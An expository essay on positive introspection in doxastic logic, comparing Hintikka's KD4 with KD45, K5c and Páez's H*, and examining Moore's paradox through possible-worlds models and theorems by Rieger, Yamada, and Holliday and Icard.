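# Positive introspection in the logic of belief

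## The principle, Hintikka's logic and its rivals

Positive introspection is the principle that whoever believes something also believes that she believes it. On this principle, a woman who believes that the library is open also believes that she believes it is open. The principle belongs to doxastic logic, the logic of belief (from the Greek *doxa*, opinion), which developed alongside the logic of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* traces the formal study of the field to work by Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951, and treats Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) as its foundational text. Hintikka built positive introspection into his logic of belief. Most writers now assume a logic that keeps it and adds negative introspection, the principle that whoever does not believe something believes that she does not believe it.

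Bp stands for "the agent believes that p" and BBp for "the agent believes that she believes that p". Positive introspection is the formula Bp → BBp, where the arrow means "if … then". If a logician adopts this formula as an axiom, "She believes that p, but she does not believe that she believes it" becomes a contradiction (Bp ∧ ¬BBp, with ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not"). Critics reply that the sentence describes a possible state of mind. To decide who is right, we need to know what B means in these logics and what a logic of belief is a theory of.

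### Belief as truth at every accessible world

Hintikka described a believer by the possibilities she leaves open, and *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) still starts from this idea. A possible world is a way that everything might be. A world is accessible for the believer if it fits everything she believes, and she believes p exactly when p is true at every accessible world. If she has no view about p, p is true at some accessible worlds and false at others.

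What people believe is part of how things are, so each world also settles what the agent believes there and has its own accessible worlds. This allows the account to cover beliefs about beliefs. BBp is true at a world when Bp is true at every world accessible from it, which requires p to be true at every world two steps away. Two worlds can agree on all the outward facts and still differ in what someone believes. In an example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, Bob is running late for an interview with Alice and has left a message asking a friend to warn her. The worlds he leaves open include two in which exactly the same people arrive late, but Alice knows about it in only one of them.

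Positive introspection fails in the following model, which adapts a three-world diagram in Caie's *Doxastic Logic*. The believer is Ruth, and p is "the library is open".

| World | Library | Worlds accessible from it | Bp | BBp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | 1 and 2 | true | false |
| 2 | open | 2 and 3 | false | false |
| 3 | closed | 3 | false | false |

At world 1 Ruth believes that the library is open, because it is open at both worlds accessible from there. At world 2 she does not believe this, because the library is closed at world 3, which is accessible from world 2. Since world 2 is accessible from world 1, at world 1 she believes p without believing that she believes it. She does not believe that she lacks the belief either, because world 1 is accessible from itself, so she has no opinion about whether she believes p.

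### The axioms and the numbering

Every model of this kind, whatever its pattern of accessibility, satisfies axiom K, B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq), so an agent who believes a conditional and its antecedent also believes the consequent. Every such model also satisfies the rule of necessitation, so the agent believes every theorem of the logic. Together, K and necessitation imply that she believes every logical consequence of her beliefs, including tautologies of any length. Rieger (2015) concedes this in *Moore's Paradox, Introspection and Doxastic Logic* but is not worried by it, because he wants the principles that an ideally rational agent would obey. In his view, a person who disbelieves a very long tautology is being irrational, but excusably so.

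Further axioms restrict which worlds are accessible from which. Axiom D, Bp → ¬B¬p, keeps the agent from believing both a sentence and its negation. It corresponds to *serial* accessibility, which means that every world has at least one world accessible from it. An agent at a world with no accessible worlds would believe everything, since any sentence is true at every member of an empty set. Nobody adds the axiom Bp → p, because even an ideal reasoner can be misled by evidence, and so a world need not be accessible from itself.

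Axiom 4 is positive introspection, Bp → BBp. It corresponds to *transitive* accessibility, which means that if v is accessible from w, and u from v, then u is accessible from w. To see why the axiom holds when accessibility is transitive, suppose Bp is true at w and take any world v accessible from w. By transitivity, every world accessible from v is also accessible from w, so p is true at all of them and Bp is true at v. Since v was any accessible world, BBp is true at w. Ruth's model is not transitive, because world 3 can be reached from world 1 in two steps but not in one. Either of two changes restores transitivity. If world 3 is made accessible from world 1, Ruth no longer believes at world 1 that the library is open. If world 3 is instead made inaccessible from world 2, she believes at world 2 that the library is open, so at world 1 she believes that she believes it. Both changes satisfy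 the axiom, which requires only that she not believe the library is open without believing that she believes it.

Axiom 5 is negative introspection, ¬Bp → B¬Bp. It corresponds to *Euclidean* accessibility, which means that if v and u are both accessible from w, then u is accessible from v. If Ruth does not believe p at w, then p is false at some world u accessible from w. The Euclidean condition makes u accessible from every world v that is accessible from w, so she does not believe p at any of those worlds either. The first way of mending her model, which makes world 3 accessible from world 1, secures positive introspection at every world but does not satisfy the Euclidean condition. At world 2, Ruth does not believe that the library is closed, since she considers it possible that it is open. But she also considers world 3 possible, and there she does believe that the library is closed.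 So at world 2 she lacks this belief and does not believe that she lacks it.

Transitivity means that at every accessible world, the agent believes at least everything she believes at the actual world, while the Euclidean condition means that she believes nothing there that she doesn't believe at the actual world. If she satisfies both conditions and her beliefs are consistent, she has exactly the same beliefs at every accessible world, and her view of her own beliefs is complete and free of error.

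| Logic | Axioms besides K | What accessibility must be like |
|---|---|---|
| KD | D | serial |
| K5c | 5c, which implies D | from each world w, some accessible world has no accessible worlds that w lacks |
| KD4 | D and 4 | serial and transitive |
| KD45 | D, 4 and 5 | serial, transitive and Euclidean |

All four logics include necessitation. For KD, KD4 and KD45, Caie states the standard result that a formula is a theorem exactly when it is true at every world of every model that meets the logic's condition. So a contradiction in one of these logics is a formula that is true at no world of any model the logic allows. Bp ∧ ¬BBp is a contradiction in KD4 and KD45 but not in KD, as the table for Ruth proves.

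The distinctive axiom of Rieger's logic, K5c, is negative infallibility, B¬Bp → ¬Bp, which says that whoever believes that she does not believe p does not believe p. Transitivity imposes a condition on every accessible world, while 5c requires only that at least one accessible world meet it. Ruth's original model satisfies 5c because each of her worlds is accessible from itself. Under K5c, Ruth cannot mistakenly believe that she lacks a belief, but she may have no opinion about whether she has it.

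In *Moore's Paradox and the Logic of Belief*, a 2020 critique of Hintikka, Páez argues against positive introspection, Bp → BBp. He calls it "axiom (5)" because of its place in his article, but it is usually called axiom 4, and in a footnote he himself classes the system that contains it as KD4. His argument does not concern the standard axiom 5. He proposes replacing positive introspection with Bp → ¬B¬Bp, the contrapositive of negative infallibility.

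KD4 and KD45 both contain positive introspection, but only KD45 contains negative introspection, so it rules out some formulas that KD4 allows, such as ¬Bp ∧ ¬B¬Bp. An argument against positive introspection counts equally against both logics and favours something like KD or K5c. Someone choosing between KD4 and KD45 has already accepted positive introspection and is deciding whether to accept negative introspection as well.

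### Hintikka's model sets

Hintikka's 1962 book uses a different apparatus. Hendricks and Symons (2006), in *Where's the Bridge?*, point out that its key notion is the model set, and that Hintikka later called philosophers' habit of speaking of possible worlds "a symptom of intellectual megalomania". A model set is a set of sentences that partially describes a possible state of affairs. It must satisfy some modest conditions: if it contains p, it does not contain ¬p; if it contains a conjunction, it contains both conjuncts; and if it contains a disjunction, it contains at least one disjunct. Alongside B, Hintikka used an operator C, where Cp means that p is compatible with everything the agent believes. Denying that the agent believes p is therefore the same as asserting C¬p.

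Other conditions connect a model set to its alternatives, which describe states of affairs compatible with what the agent believes. If Bp is in a model set, p is in every alternative to it. If Cp is in the set, p is in at least one alternative. The most important condition here is Hintikka's (C.BB*), which requires that if Bp is in a model set, both p and Bp are in every alternative.

To prove a formula in this system, one assumes that some model set contains its negation and derives a contradiction. For positive introspection, suppose a model set contains both Bp and ¬BBp. The second sentence amounts to C¬Bp, so some alternative contains ¬Bp. By (C.BB*) the same alternative contains Bp, and no model set contains both. The proof is this short because (C.BB*) is positive introspection put in terms of sentences and alternatives, so the case for the principle depends on the reasons for accepting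 the condition.

Hintikka's argument, on page 24 of his book as Páez presents it, starts from consistency. If someone's beliefs are consistent, they could all be true while she still holds them, and anything compatible with them could be true at the same time. Formally, if the set {Bq₁, …, Bqₖ, Cp} is consistent, so is {Bq₁, …, Bqₖ, q₁, …, qₖ, p}. If Ruth believes q, and it were compatible with her beliefs that she does not, then, with ¬Bq as p, the set {Bq, q, ¬Bq} would have to be consistent. It is not, because it contains both Bq and ¬Bq. So whoever believes q believes that she believes it.

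Páez objects to the phrase about giving nothing up. He grants that consistent beliefs could all be true together, but sees no obvious reason why the agent must still hold them in a situation where they are true. He would test only whether {q₁, …, qₖ, p} is consistent. His objection seems right as far as it goes. Requiring Ruth to hold her beliefs in every possibility compatible with them is the same as requiring her to believe that she holds them. Hintikka's test therefore illustrates the principle vividly but is not independent evidence for it.

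Rieger derives the same result in another way. Restated in terms of entailment, a special case of Hintikka's principle is that if a and Ba together entail b, then Ba entails Bb. Substituting Ba for b gives positive introspection. Ordinary closure under consequence is weaker because it lets the agent reason only from a, while Hintikka's principle also lets her reason from the fact that she believes a. Hintikka supported his principle by appealing to the absurdity of believing "It is raining but I do not believe it", but Rieger thinks this establishes only negative infallibility.

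### Defensible rather than consistent

Hintikka was careful about what his proofs established. Where other logicians call a sentence consistent, he called it *defensible*, and where they call it valid he called it *self-sustaining*. Titiev (1980), in *On Self-Sustenance in Systems of Epistemic Logic*, quotes the passage that explains the choice. Hintikka's results hold only for worlds whose inhabitants all think through, right to the end, what their knowledge implies. A self-sustaining sentence is true in all such worlds, and a defensible one in at least one. (Titiev goes on to show that this explanation does not quite fit Hintikka's full system, where a conditional and its antecedent can both be self-sustaining while the consequent is not. His counterexample needs identities between the names of agents, and the formulas about belief at issue here contain none.)

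An indefensible sentence may therefore be true. According to Hendricks and Symons, a person of whom it is true is lazy, sloppy or in some way cognitively incapable. They quote Hintikka's example of a man who says that he knows p but does not know whether q. If someone then shows him, by an argument he is willing to accept, that p entails q, it would be irrational of him to go on saying that he does not know whether q.

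The illustration suits axiom K very well but positive introspection less well. "The library is open" entails nothing about Ruth, so she could deduce its consequences forever without learning what she believes. To argue her into the missing belief, a friend would need the further premise that she believes the library is open, and she has no opinion about that premise. So axiom 4 does not follow even if we idealize her powers of deduction without limit.

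Rieger reports that Hintikka explicitly rejected, on pages 53 to 57, any use of introspection to justify his principles of rationality, so he could not support the premise by saying that Ruth looks inward and finds the belief there. The usual name of axiom 4, "positive introspection", suggests a defence that its first advocate did not want. Without that defence, he relies heavily on the sentence about the rain.

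Hintikka did not accept negative introspection, and Rieger classes the logic of belief he used as equivalent to KD4. The asymmetry between positive and negative introspection comes from the consistency test, which carries the agent's beliefs over into each alternative but not her failures to believe. In an alternative she may therefore believe more than she actually does, but never less.

Hintikka's reason for rejecting negative introspection concerned knowledge. According to Vincent Hendricks's chapter in Kolak and Symons's *Quantifiers, Questions and Quantum Physics* (2004), he held that introspection alone should not license agents to ascertain whether they know a given proposition. If Ruth falsely believes that the library is open, she does not know that it is, and introspection cannot tell her so. Hendricks also describes Wolfgang Lenzen's result that, given three other assumptions,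 negative introspection implies that nobody believes anything she does not know. The assumptions are that whoever believes p believes that she knows it (Bp → BKp, where B stands for belief and K for knowledge), that knowledge implies belief, and that beliefs are consistent. Negative introspection adds that whoever does not know p knows that she does not. Someone who believed p without knowing it would then know, and hence believe, that she did not know it. But she would also believe that she did know it, so her beliefs would be inconsistent. The argument fails in Hintikka's system for two reasons, because he rejected both negative introspection and Bp → BKp, the latter as demanding "an unrealistically high standard of defensibility" of people's beliefs.

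None of this applies to negative introspection for belief. Whether Ruth believes that the library is open does not depend on whether it is open, so she can be wrong about the library without being wrong about what she believes. Páez complains that Hintikka modelled the logic of belief too closely on the logic of knowledge, which may be why Hintikka's logic of belief lacks negative introspection. His logic of knowledge, S4, consists of K, necessitation, axiom 4 and the axiom that whatever one knows is true. Replacing the last axiom with D gives KD4, which does not include negative introspection. This does not show that a logic of belief is better without it.

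### What a counterexample would prove

If somebody really is like Ruth at world 1, what follows depends on what the logic is about, and Caie distinguishes three answers. A doxastic logic may describe the beliefs of actual agents, describe some idealized state of belief, or set the standards an agent's beliefs must meet to be rational.

If the logic describes actual believers, Ruth is a counterexample to axiom 4. Even without her, necessitation looks hopeless on this reading, because nobody seems to believe every theorem. A defender has to argue from the nature of belief that these failures are only apparent. Caie cites David Lewis's proposal that a person's beliefs come in separate fragments, each consistent and closed under consequence, so that she can believe p in one fragment and "if p then q" in another without believing q in either. He also cites Sydney Shoemaker, who argued that in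 at least some cases positive introspection holds as part of what it is to have a belief, and Timothy Williamson, whose arguments seriously challenge both introspection principles. A well-described person who believes p without believing that she believes it would be strong evidence against positive introspection.

On the idealized reading, Ruth's case doesn't refute the principle, since she may fall short of the ideal. Hintikka defended the matching principle for knowledge, that whoever knows p knows that she knows it, in the same way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle*, by 1970 he was defending it only for a very strong concept of knowledge, which requires evidence so conclusive that no further inquiry could give one reason to stop believing. Animals and young children, who know things but have no concept of knowledge, are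 then not counterexamples. A similarly strong concept of belief is harder to define, because one can believe something without conclusive evidence.

Caie doubts that the idealized reading leaves any substantive question about which logic is right. One may study agents who are consistent and positively introspective but not negatively so, or agents who are neither, and each idealization may be useful for some purpose. He finds it implausible that any one of them is much more important than the rest. If he is right, KD4 and KD45 describe different imaginary believers, and the choice between them depends only on which believer suits the theorist's purpose. Some questions would remain, because theorists cannot stipulate whether an ideal agent could exist or whether one part of the ideal follows from another. Ruth's model answers a question of the second kind by showing that an agent can be consistent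 and deductively perfect and still violate axiom 4.

On the normative reading, Ruth is a counterexample only if there is nothing irrational about her. Showing that such people exist is not enough, because people also contradict themselves, and that does not refute the norm of consistency. Caie warns against confusing this reading with the idealized one. In an example he admits is somewhat facile, an ideal agent would presumably believe that she is ideal, but a rational person who is not ideal has no obligation to believe that she is. So one can hold that people ought to be consistent and to believe what follows from their beliefs, but deny that they ought to know what they believe. Rieger leans towards this view, because a weakness in introspection seems to him more like bad eyesight than like believing a contradiction.

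Much of the disagreement between Hintikka and Páez comes from their reading the logic differently. Páez observes that someone can believe p without having any belief about that belief, and concludes that Bp ∧ ¬BBp should not be a contradiction. His argument concerns actual believers, but Hintikka claimed only that the formula is indefensible, so he could accept the observation and keep his axiom. To refute him, Páez would need a believer whose lack of the second belief is not due to carelessness, slowness or confusion.

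## "It is raining but I do not believe it"

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly say that they went to the pictures last Tuesday but do not believe they did. Philosophers call such a sentence a Moore sentence, and the usual example is now "It is raining but I do not believe it", or p ∧ ¬Bp in symbols. Hintikka's defence of positive introspection relied on the absurdity of believing a Moore sentence, so the case for the axiom depends a good deal on how far this absurdity supports it.

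The sentence can be true. It may be raining while Ruth, who has not looked outside, does not believe that it is. Van Fraassen (2022), in *A Landscape of Logics Beyond the Deduction Theorem (and Moore's Paradox)*, makes the same point in the first person. He has no view about whether it is raining in Peking. So either it is raining there and he does not believe that it is, or it is not raining there and he does not believe that it isn't. He can work out that one of these sentences is true, but he cannot sincerely assert either.

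Páez lists three small changes that remove the absurdity. A speaker may say "It is raining but he does not believe it", "It was raining but I did not believe it", or "Suppose it is raining but I do not believe it". An ordinary contradiction remains contradictory after any of these changes. Hintikka's explanation was that the Moore sentence is "necessarily unbelievable by the speaker", because B(p ∧ ¬Bp) is inconsistent even though p ∧ ¬Bp is consistent. This fits all three changes. Bob can believe that it is raining and that Ruth does not believe it, because nothing in the logic ties his beliefs to hers. A speaker who uses the past tense is expressing a current belief about a belief she lacked earlier, and a person can suppose something without believing it.

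### The contradiction in KD4

In KD4 the proof takes five lines.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B(p ∧ ¬Bp) | assumption |
| 2 | Bp | from 1, by necessitation and K |
| 3 | B¬Bp | from 1, by necessitation and K |
| 4 | BBp | from 2, by axiom 4 |
| 5 | ¬B¬Bp | from 4, by axiom D |

Lines 2 and 3 hold because a conjunction implies each of its conjuncts. Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other, so in KD4 nobody believes a Moore sentence.

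The same proof can be given in terms of possible worlds. Suppose that at every world accessible from w, it is raining and Ruth does not believe that it is. Since accessibility is serial, at least one world v is accessible from w. Ruth does not believe at v that it is raining, so some world u where it is not raining is accessible from v. By transitivity, u is also accessible from w, so it is raining at u, which is a contradiction.

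An agent who satisfies axiom 4 need not believe "If it is raining, then I believe it is raining", which would be a claim to know everything about the weather. Van Fraassen explains why by considering a believer who satisfies both axiom 4 and its converse, BBp → Bp, whom he calls self-transparent. Whenever she believes p she also believes Bp, so in her own thinking she may infer "I believe it is raining" from "It is raining". But she may not make this inference under a supposition and then accept the conditional. If she could, she would reason that either it is raining and she believes that it is, or it is not raining and she believes that it is not. She would conclude that she has a view about whether it is raining in Peking when she has none.

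### Two logics that allow the belief

The proof needs both D and axiom 4. Without D, the agent may believe everything, including Moore sentences. To show what happens without axiom 4, *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Yamada 2026) gives a model with two worlds, each of which can access only the other.

| World | Raining | Accessible | Bp | p ∧ ¬Bp | B(p ∧ ¬Bp) |
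|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 2 | true | false | true |
| 2 | yes | 1 | false | true | false |

Every world has an accessible world, so this is a model of KD. At world 2 it is raining, but the only world Ruth considers possible is dry, so the Moore sentence is true there. At world 1 she considers only world 2 possible and so believes the Moore sentence. She is wrong about the rain and about her own beliefs, since she does believe that it is raining.

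KD allows belief in any consistent sentence. Yamada proves this by taking a model in which the sentence is true at some world w and adding a new world from which only w is accessible. The agent believes the sentence at the new world. Similarly, van Fraassen argues that a robot simulating rational belief would accept Moore sentences if its designers programmed it only to avoid logical falsehoods.

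Negative introspection does not help. Yamada's second model satisfies D and axiom 5 but not axiom 4.

| World | Raining | Accessible | Bp | p ∧ ¬Bp | B(p ∧ ¬Bp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 2 | true | false | true |
| 2 | yes | 2 and 3 | false | true | false |
| 3 | no | 2 and 3 | false | false | false |

Worlds 2 and 3 see themselves and each other, which makes the model Euclidean. It is not transitive, because world 3 can be reached from world 1 in two steps but not in one. At world 1 Ruth again believes the Moore sentence. Negative introspection does not rule this out, because it applies only when she lacks a belief, and at world 1 she believes that it is raining but also believes that she lacks this belief.

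### "It is raining, and I believe it is not"

Moore's puzzle has a second form, p ∧ B¬p, in which the speaker admits to believing that p is false, rather than just to not believing p. This sentence can also be true, since it is true of anyone who wrongly believes that it isn't raining. In the two-world model above, it is true at world 2, so at world 1 Ruth believes both this sentence and the original.

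Rieger proves that any logic at least as strong as KD that rules out belief in the original Moore sentence also rules out belief in the variant, p ∧ B¬p. Suppose Ruth believes the variant. Then she believes p, and she believes that she believes not-p. By necessitation she also believes the instance of axiom D which says that if she believes not-p, then she does not believe p. She therefore believes that she does not believe p. Since she also believes p, she believes the original Moore sentence.

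The converse fails, because KD5 excludes the variant but allows the original. Suppose an agent in KD5 believes the variant. She then believes p and believes that she believes not-p. If she did not believe not-p, by axiom 5 she would believe that she did not, and her beliefs would be inconsistent. So she believes not-p as well as p, which contradicts D. Jane Heal proposed in 1994 to solve Moore's paradox with a version of the principle used here, that whoever believes that she believes something does believe it. Rieger cites Green and Williams's objection that this deals only with the variant.

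The two sentences also differ in whether the agent can consider them possible when they are true. If Ruth has no view about the weather, she can admit that it may be raining without her believing it. If she believes that it is not raining, then it is not raining in any world she considers possible, so she rejects "It is raining and I believe it is not" even when it is true.

### What the absurdity supports

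According to Rieger, Hintikka called belief in a Moore sentence "clearly inconsistent" when he argued from the absurdity to the axiom on page 25 of his book. Páez states the argument using the formula Bp ∧ (Bp → B¬Bp), which Hintikka thought he needed the axiom to refute. The formula describes someone who believes that it is raining and who, if she believes this, also believes that she does not believe it. Bp and B¬Bp are therefore both true of her, which by K and necessitation is equivalent to believing the Moore sentence.

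The absurdity concerns someone who believes p and believes that she doesn't. Positive introspection also excludes someone who believes p and has no opinion about whether she does. Given D, the axiom is equivalent to two requirements on anyone who believes p. First, she must have some view about whether she believes it, Bp → (BBp ∨ B¬Bp). Second, she must not believe that she doesn't, Bp → ¬B¬Bp. The absurdity of the sentence about the rain supports only the second requirement.

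In the model of Ruth and the library, axiom 4 fails at world 1 because she has no such view there. Yet she doesn't believe a Moore sentence at any world. Every world is accessible from itself, so any Moore sentence she believed at a world would be true there, and she would both believe and not believe the same thing. Ruth can therefore avoid believing Moore sentences at every world she considers possible, even without positive introspection.

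Hintikka could reply that he meant axiom 4 as the best explanation of the absurdity, not the only one. Axiom 4 would then have to explain the absurdity better than the requirement Bp → ¬B¬Bp does by itself. This requirement is equivalent by contraposition to B¬Bp → ¬Bp, which is negative infallibility, or 5c. Axioms 4 and D together imply it, as lines 4 and 5 of the proof above show. But it is weaker than axiom 4 and explains the absurdity just as well.

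### Rieger's theorem

Someone might still worry that 5c was made to measure for one sentence, and that other beliefs just as bad slip past it. Rieger proves that none do, given a definition of what makes a Moore belief bad. He calls a sentence a *Moorean* if it meets two conditions in KD:

1. a is consistent, so KD does not prove ¬a.
2. a cannot be true if the agent believes it, so KD proves ¬(Ba ∧ a).

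The Moore sentence, "p but I do not believe p", is consistent, but it cannot be true when the speaker believes it, because she then believes p and the second half is false. The variant "p but I believe not-p" also cannot be both true and believed if the speaker's beliefs are consistent, because she would have to believe both p and not-p.

The theorem is that a logic extending KD makes belief in each Moorean sentence a contradiction if and only if the logic contains K5c. So K5c is the weakest extension of KD that excludes all these beliefs.

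For one direction, suppose that a logic contains K5c, that a is Moorean, and that the agent believes a. By condition 2, a → ¬Ba is a theorem. The agent believes this theorem by necessitation, so by K she believes ¬Ba. By axiom 5c, B¬Ba → ¬Ba, so she does not believe a, which contradicts the assumption.

For the other direction, suppose that a logic does not contain 5c, B¬Bp → ¬Bp, as a theorem. Then the logic allows an agent for whom B¬Bp and Bp are both true. Such an agent believes the Moorean sentence p ∧ ¬Bp, so the logic does not rule out belief in every Moorean sentence.

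The word "every" matters in the theorem because KD5 excludes belief in the variant, which is Moorean, but does not contain 5c. Rieger compares ten logics formed by adding combinations of five such principles to KD, and finds that six exclude both of Moore's forms. The table gives the results for five of the ten.

| Logic | Belief in "p, but I do not believe p" | Belief in "p, and I believe not-p" |
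|---|---|---|
| KD | allowed | allowed |
| KD5 | allowed | contradiction |
| K5c | contradiction | contradiction |
| KD4 | contradiction | contradiction |
| KD45 | contradiction | contradiction |

Rieger uses the theorem to justify 5c as a rule for avoiding guaranteed error, without appealing to introspection. An ideal agent should not be blamed for a false belief that comes from misleading evidence, but a person who believes a Moorean sentence is certain to have a false belief whatever the world is like.

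Rieger credits a referee with raising a difficulty, the preface paradox. An author may have good evidence for every statement in her book and also good reason to think that the book contains a mistake. At least one of her beliefs must then be false, yet she seems reasonable, which suggests that guaranteed error is not always irrational. I do not think this counts much against 5c in particular, since the author's beliefs already conflict with K and D, which every logic here contains. Also, nobody can tell which of the author's beliefs is false, whereas someone who believes both p and that she does not believe p is wrong specifically about whether she believes p.

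K5c does not meet a condition that Peter Milne suggested for logics of belief in 1993, that if a logic makes it impossible to believe a sentence, the sentence should be a contradiction. KD meets this condition, but no logic that excludes Moore beliefs can, because Moore sentences are consistent. Rieger concludes from the paradox that it can be irrational to believe something consistent, and he reports that Milne has since given up the condition. Milne's companion condition is that an agent should believe as a matter of logic only what is a theorem. K5c and KD4 both satisfy this second condition, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

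### Páez's system H*

Páez had arrived at the same axiom in a draft of his article dated June 1997, eighteen years before Rieger described K5c as a logic that nobody had studied. The system in the draft, which Páez calls H*, has three axioms besides the tautologies of propositional logic. Cp is again short for ¬B¬p.

| Páez's label | Axiom | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq) | K |
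| A2 | Bp → Cp | D |
| A3 | Bp → CBp | 5c |

A3 is Bp → ¬B¬Bp. Páez also changes the corresponding condition on model sets. Hintikka required that if Bp is in a model set, Bp is in every alternative to that set. Páez requires only that Bp be in at least one alternative, and he calls this condition (C.CB).

He then refutes the formula that Hintikka thought required the stronger axiom. Suppose some model set contains Bp ∧ (Bp → B¬Bp). It contains both conjuncts, so by modus ponens it contains B¬Bp. By (C.CB), some alternative contains Bp. The original set contains B¬Bp, so every alternative, including this one, contains ¬Bp. No model set can contain both Bp and ¬Bp, so the formula is a contradiction in H*.

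This answers Hintikka's argument. Páez gives a similar proof that B(p ∧ ¬Bp) is contradictory, and notes that Hintikka admitted at one point that he could do without his stronger condition in this proof. The two-world model shows that some condition must replace it, and (C.CB) is enough.

In a footnote added to the published version, Páez describes Rieger's approach as adding the negation of a Moore belief to KD, and says that this "seems equally ad hoc". He says his own proposal rests on a new reading of the operator C. The criticism is hard to sustain, because the axiom he adds, A3, is the same one. His new reading of C doesn't yield A3, since it requires only that a person's beliefs could all be true together. Someone who believes p and believes that she doesn't believe p meets this requirement, because p and ¬Bp can both be true. The new reading gives Páez a reason to drop positive introspection,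 but he has to add A3 separately. He supports it with the intuition that in some of the situations where p is true, the agent believes p. Rieger at least offers an argument for the axiom, based on avoiding false belief.

There is also a gap in H* as Páez prints it. Its only rule of inference is modus ponens, so it lacks necessitation. The refutation of Bp ∧ (Bp → B¬Bp) still works, since A3 leads directly from Bp to ¬B¬Bp, but the three axioms cannot refute B(p ∧ ¬Bp). An agent whose only belief is the Moore sentence p ∧ ¬Bp satisfies all three. She satisfies A1 because she believes no conditionals, A2 because she does not believe the negation of her belief, and A3 because she does not believe that she lacks it. Without necessitation, H* does not require her to believe p when she believes a conjunction that contains it.

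Páez's proof works because he uses model sets, and a model set that contains a conjunction also contains its conjuncts. The omission therefore looks like an oversight, and adding necessitation repairs it. For a single agent, H* is then exactly K5c. Axiom A2 also becomes redundant, by an argument of Rieger's. If an agent believed some sentence and its negation, she would believe everything, including that she does not believe the tautology p → p. It would follow by 5c that she does not believe this tautology, but by necessitation she does.

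### "Cannot be believed" and "cannot be known"

Yamada takes a different approach and asks which sentences nobody can believe and which nobody can know. A sentence φ is *unbelievable* in a logic if Bφ is a contradiction there, and *unknowable* if φ ∧ Bφ is a contradiction. This definition treats knowledge as true belief, though most philosophers would require more. Since stricter kinds of knowledge still require true belief, a sentence that is unknowable in Yamada's sense is also unknowable in any stricter sense.

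Every unbelievable sentence is equivalent to a Moore sentence about itself. If φ is unbelievable, then φ and Bφ are never true together, so whenever φ is true the agent does not believe it. So φ is equivalent to φ ∧ ¬Bφ, which is "φ, but I do not believe φ". The argument uses no introspection axiom, and it also applies to unknowable sentences. A sentence is unknowable exactly when it is equivalent to a Moore sentence about itself. Rieger's Moorean sentences are therefore the consistent sentences that are unknowable in KD.

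The result is less surprising than it sounds, because an ordinary contradiction is trivially equivalent to a Moore sentence about itself. It also leaves some combinations of Moore sentences believable. For example, Ruth can correctly believe the disjunction (p ∧ ¬Bp) ∨ (q ∧ ¬Bq), where q is "the library is open". Suppose there are two worlds, both accessible from each, with rain only at one and an open library only at the other. At each world, Ruth believes neither p nor q, and one of them is true, so she believes the disjunction. Yamada shows that even KD45 allows this. Similarly, van Fraassen can believe that one or the other of his two sentences about Peking is true, though he cannot believe either one.

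In KD, nobody can know the Moore sentence but somebody can believe it, so a sentence can be unknowable without being unbelievable. Yamada shows that the unknowable sentences and the unbelievable ones are the same once we assume both D and axiom 4. Suppose the agent believes φ at some world w. By D, there is a world v accessible from w, and φ is true there. By transitivity, she also believes φ at v. So at v she believes φ and it is true, which means that φ is knowable.

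Yamada concludes that the Moore sentence needs KD4 to be unbelievable. This is correct among the logics the paper compares, but they do not include K5c, where Yamada's own argument also works. The argument needs only one accessible world at which the agent still believes φ, and in K5c every world has an accessible world at which she still believes everything she believes at the first. Conversely, in any extension of KD where "cannot be believed" and "cannot be known" coincide, the Moore sentence is unbelievable, so by Rieger's theorem the logic contains 5c, the axiom of negative infallibility. Negative infallibility is therefore exactly what makes the two notions coincide, and positive introspection is more than the result requires.

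Yamada also gives an unbelievable sentence from game theory that does not depend on introspection. It involves two people, Ann and Bob. Bob *assumes* a sentence if it is true at exactly the worlds he considers possible, so that it sums up everything he believes. Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler showed that Ann cannot believe the sentence "Bob assumes that Ann believes that his assumption is wrong". The contradiction arises in the same way as Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. It requires only that Ann's beliefs be consistent, whereas consistency alone does not make the Moore sentence unbelievable.

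### Telling someone a Moore sentence

Moore sentences are just as odd in the second person. If Bob tells Ruth "It is raining but you do not believe it", this may be true. But if she accepts what he says, she comes to believe that it is raining, and the sentence is no longer true. Hintikka had noticed this about the version with "know" in place of "believe", and wrote that saying it "has the effect of making what is being said false".

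Holliday and Icard (2010), in *Moorean Phenomena in Epistemic Logic*, turn the observation into a theorem. They treat learning a sentence as deleting from the model every world where it was false. When Ruth learns the Moore sentence, every world where it is not raining is deleted, so she comes to believe that it is raining. For a single agent who satisfies at least KD45, they prove that any sentence that can become false through being learned contains something like a Moore sentence, even if this is not obvious. One of their examples is p ∧ Cq ∧ B(q → ¬p), which Bob might express to Ruth as "It is raining, and for all you believe the match is on, though you believe that if the match is on it is not raining." Once she learns that it is raining, she can no longer consider it possible that the match is on, so the sentence becomes false.

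The theorem fails without negative introspection, even if the agent satisfies axiom 4. Suppose Ruth considers two worlds possible, the actual one, where it is raining, and a dry one. If the dry world were actual, she would consider only that world possible, and so would believe that it was dry. In the actual world, she has no view about the rain. Now Bob tells her, "You have no view about whether it is raining." She concludes that the dry world is not actual, because she would have a view there, and so she learns that it is raining. Bob's sentence has become false, although it was only about her beliefs. This cannot happen in KD45, because an agent with no view about the rain has no view at any world she considers possible, and so she learns nothing from Bob's sentence.

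Bob succeeds in informing Ruth only because she does not already know her own state of mind. The theorem does not show whether this is a fault in her, but it does show that KD4 and KD45 differ on how people learn, as well as on what they believe at a given time.

### Explanations that need no introspection

Moore explained the absurdity of saying "It is raining but I do not believe it" without using a logic of belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that someone who asserts something implies, but does not assert, that she believes it. The speaker therefore implies that she believes it is raining and also denies believing it. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), a study of Moore's paradox in language models, adopts this explanation and cites as an advantage that it accounts for why an actor who recites the sentence, or a student who reads it aloud, does not sound absurd,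 since neither is asserting anything.

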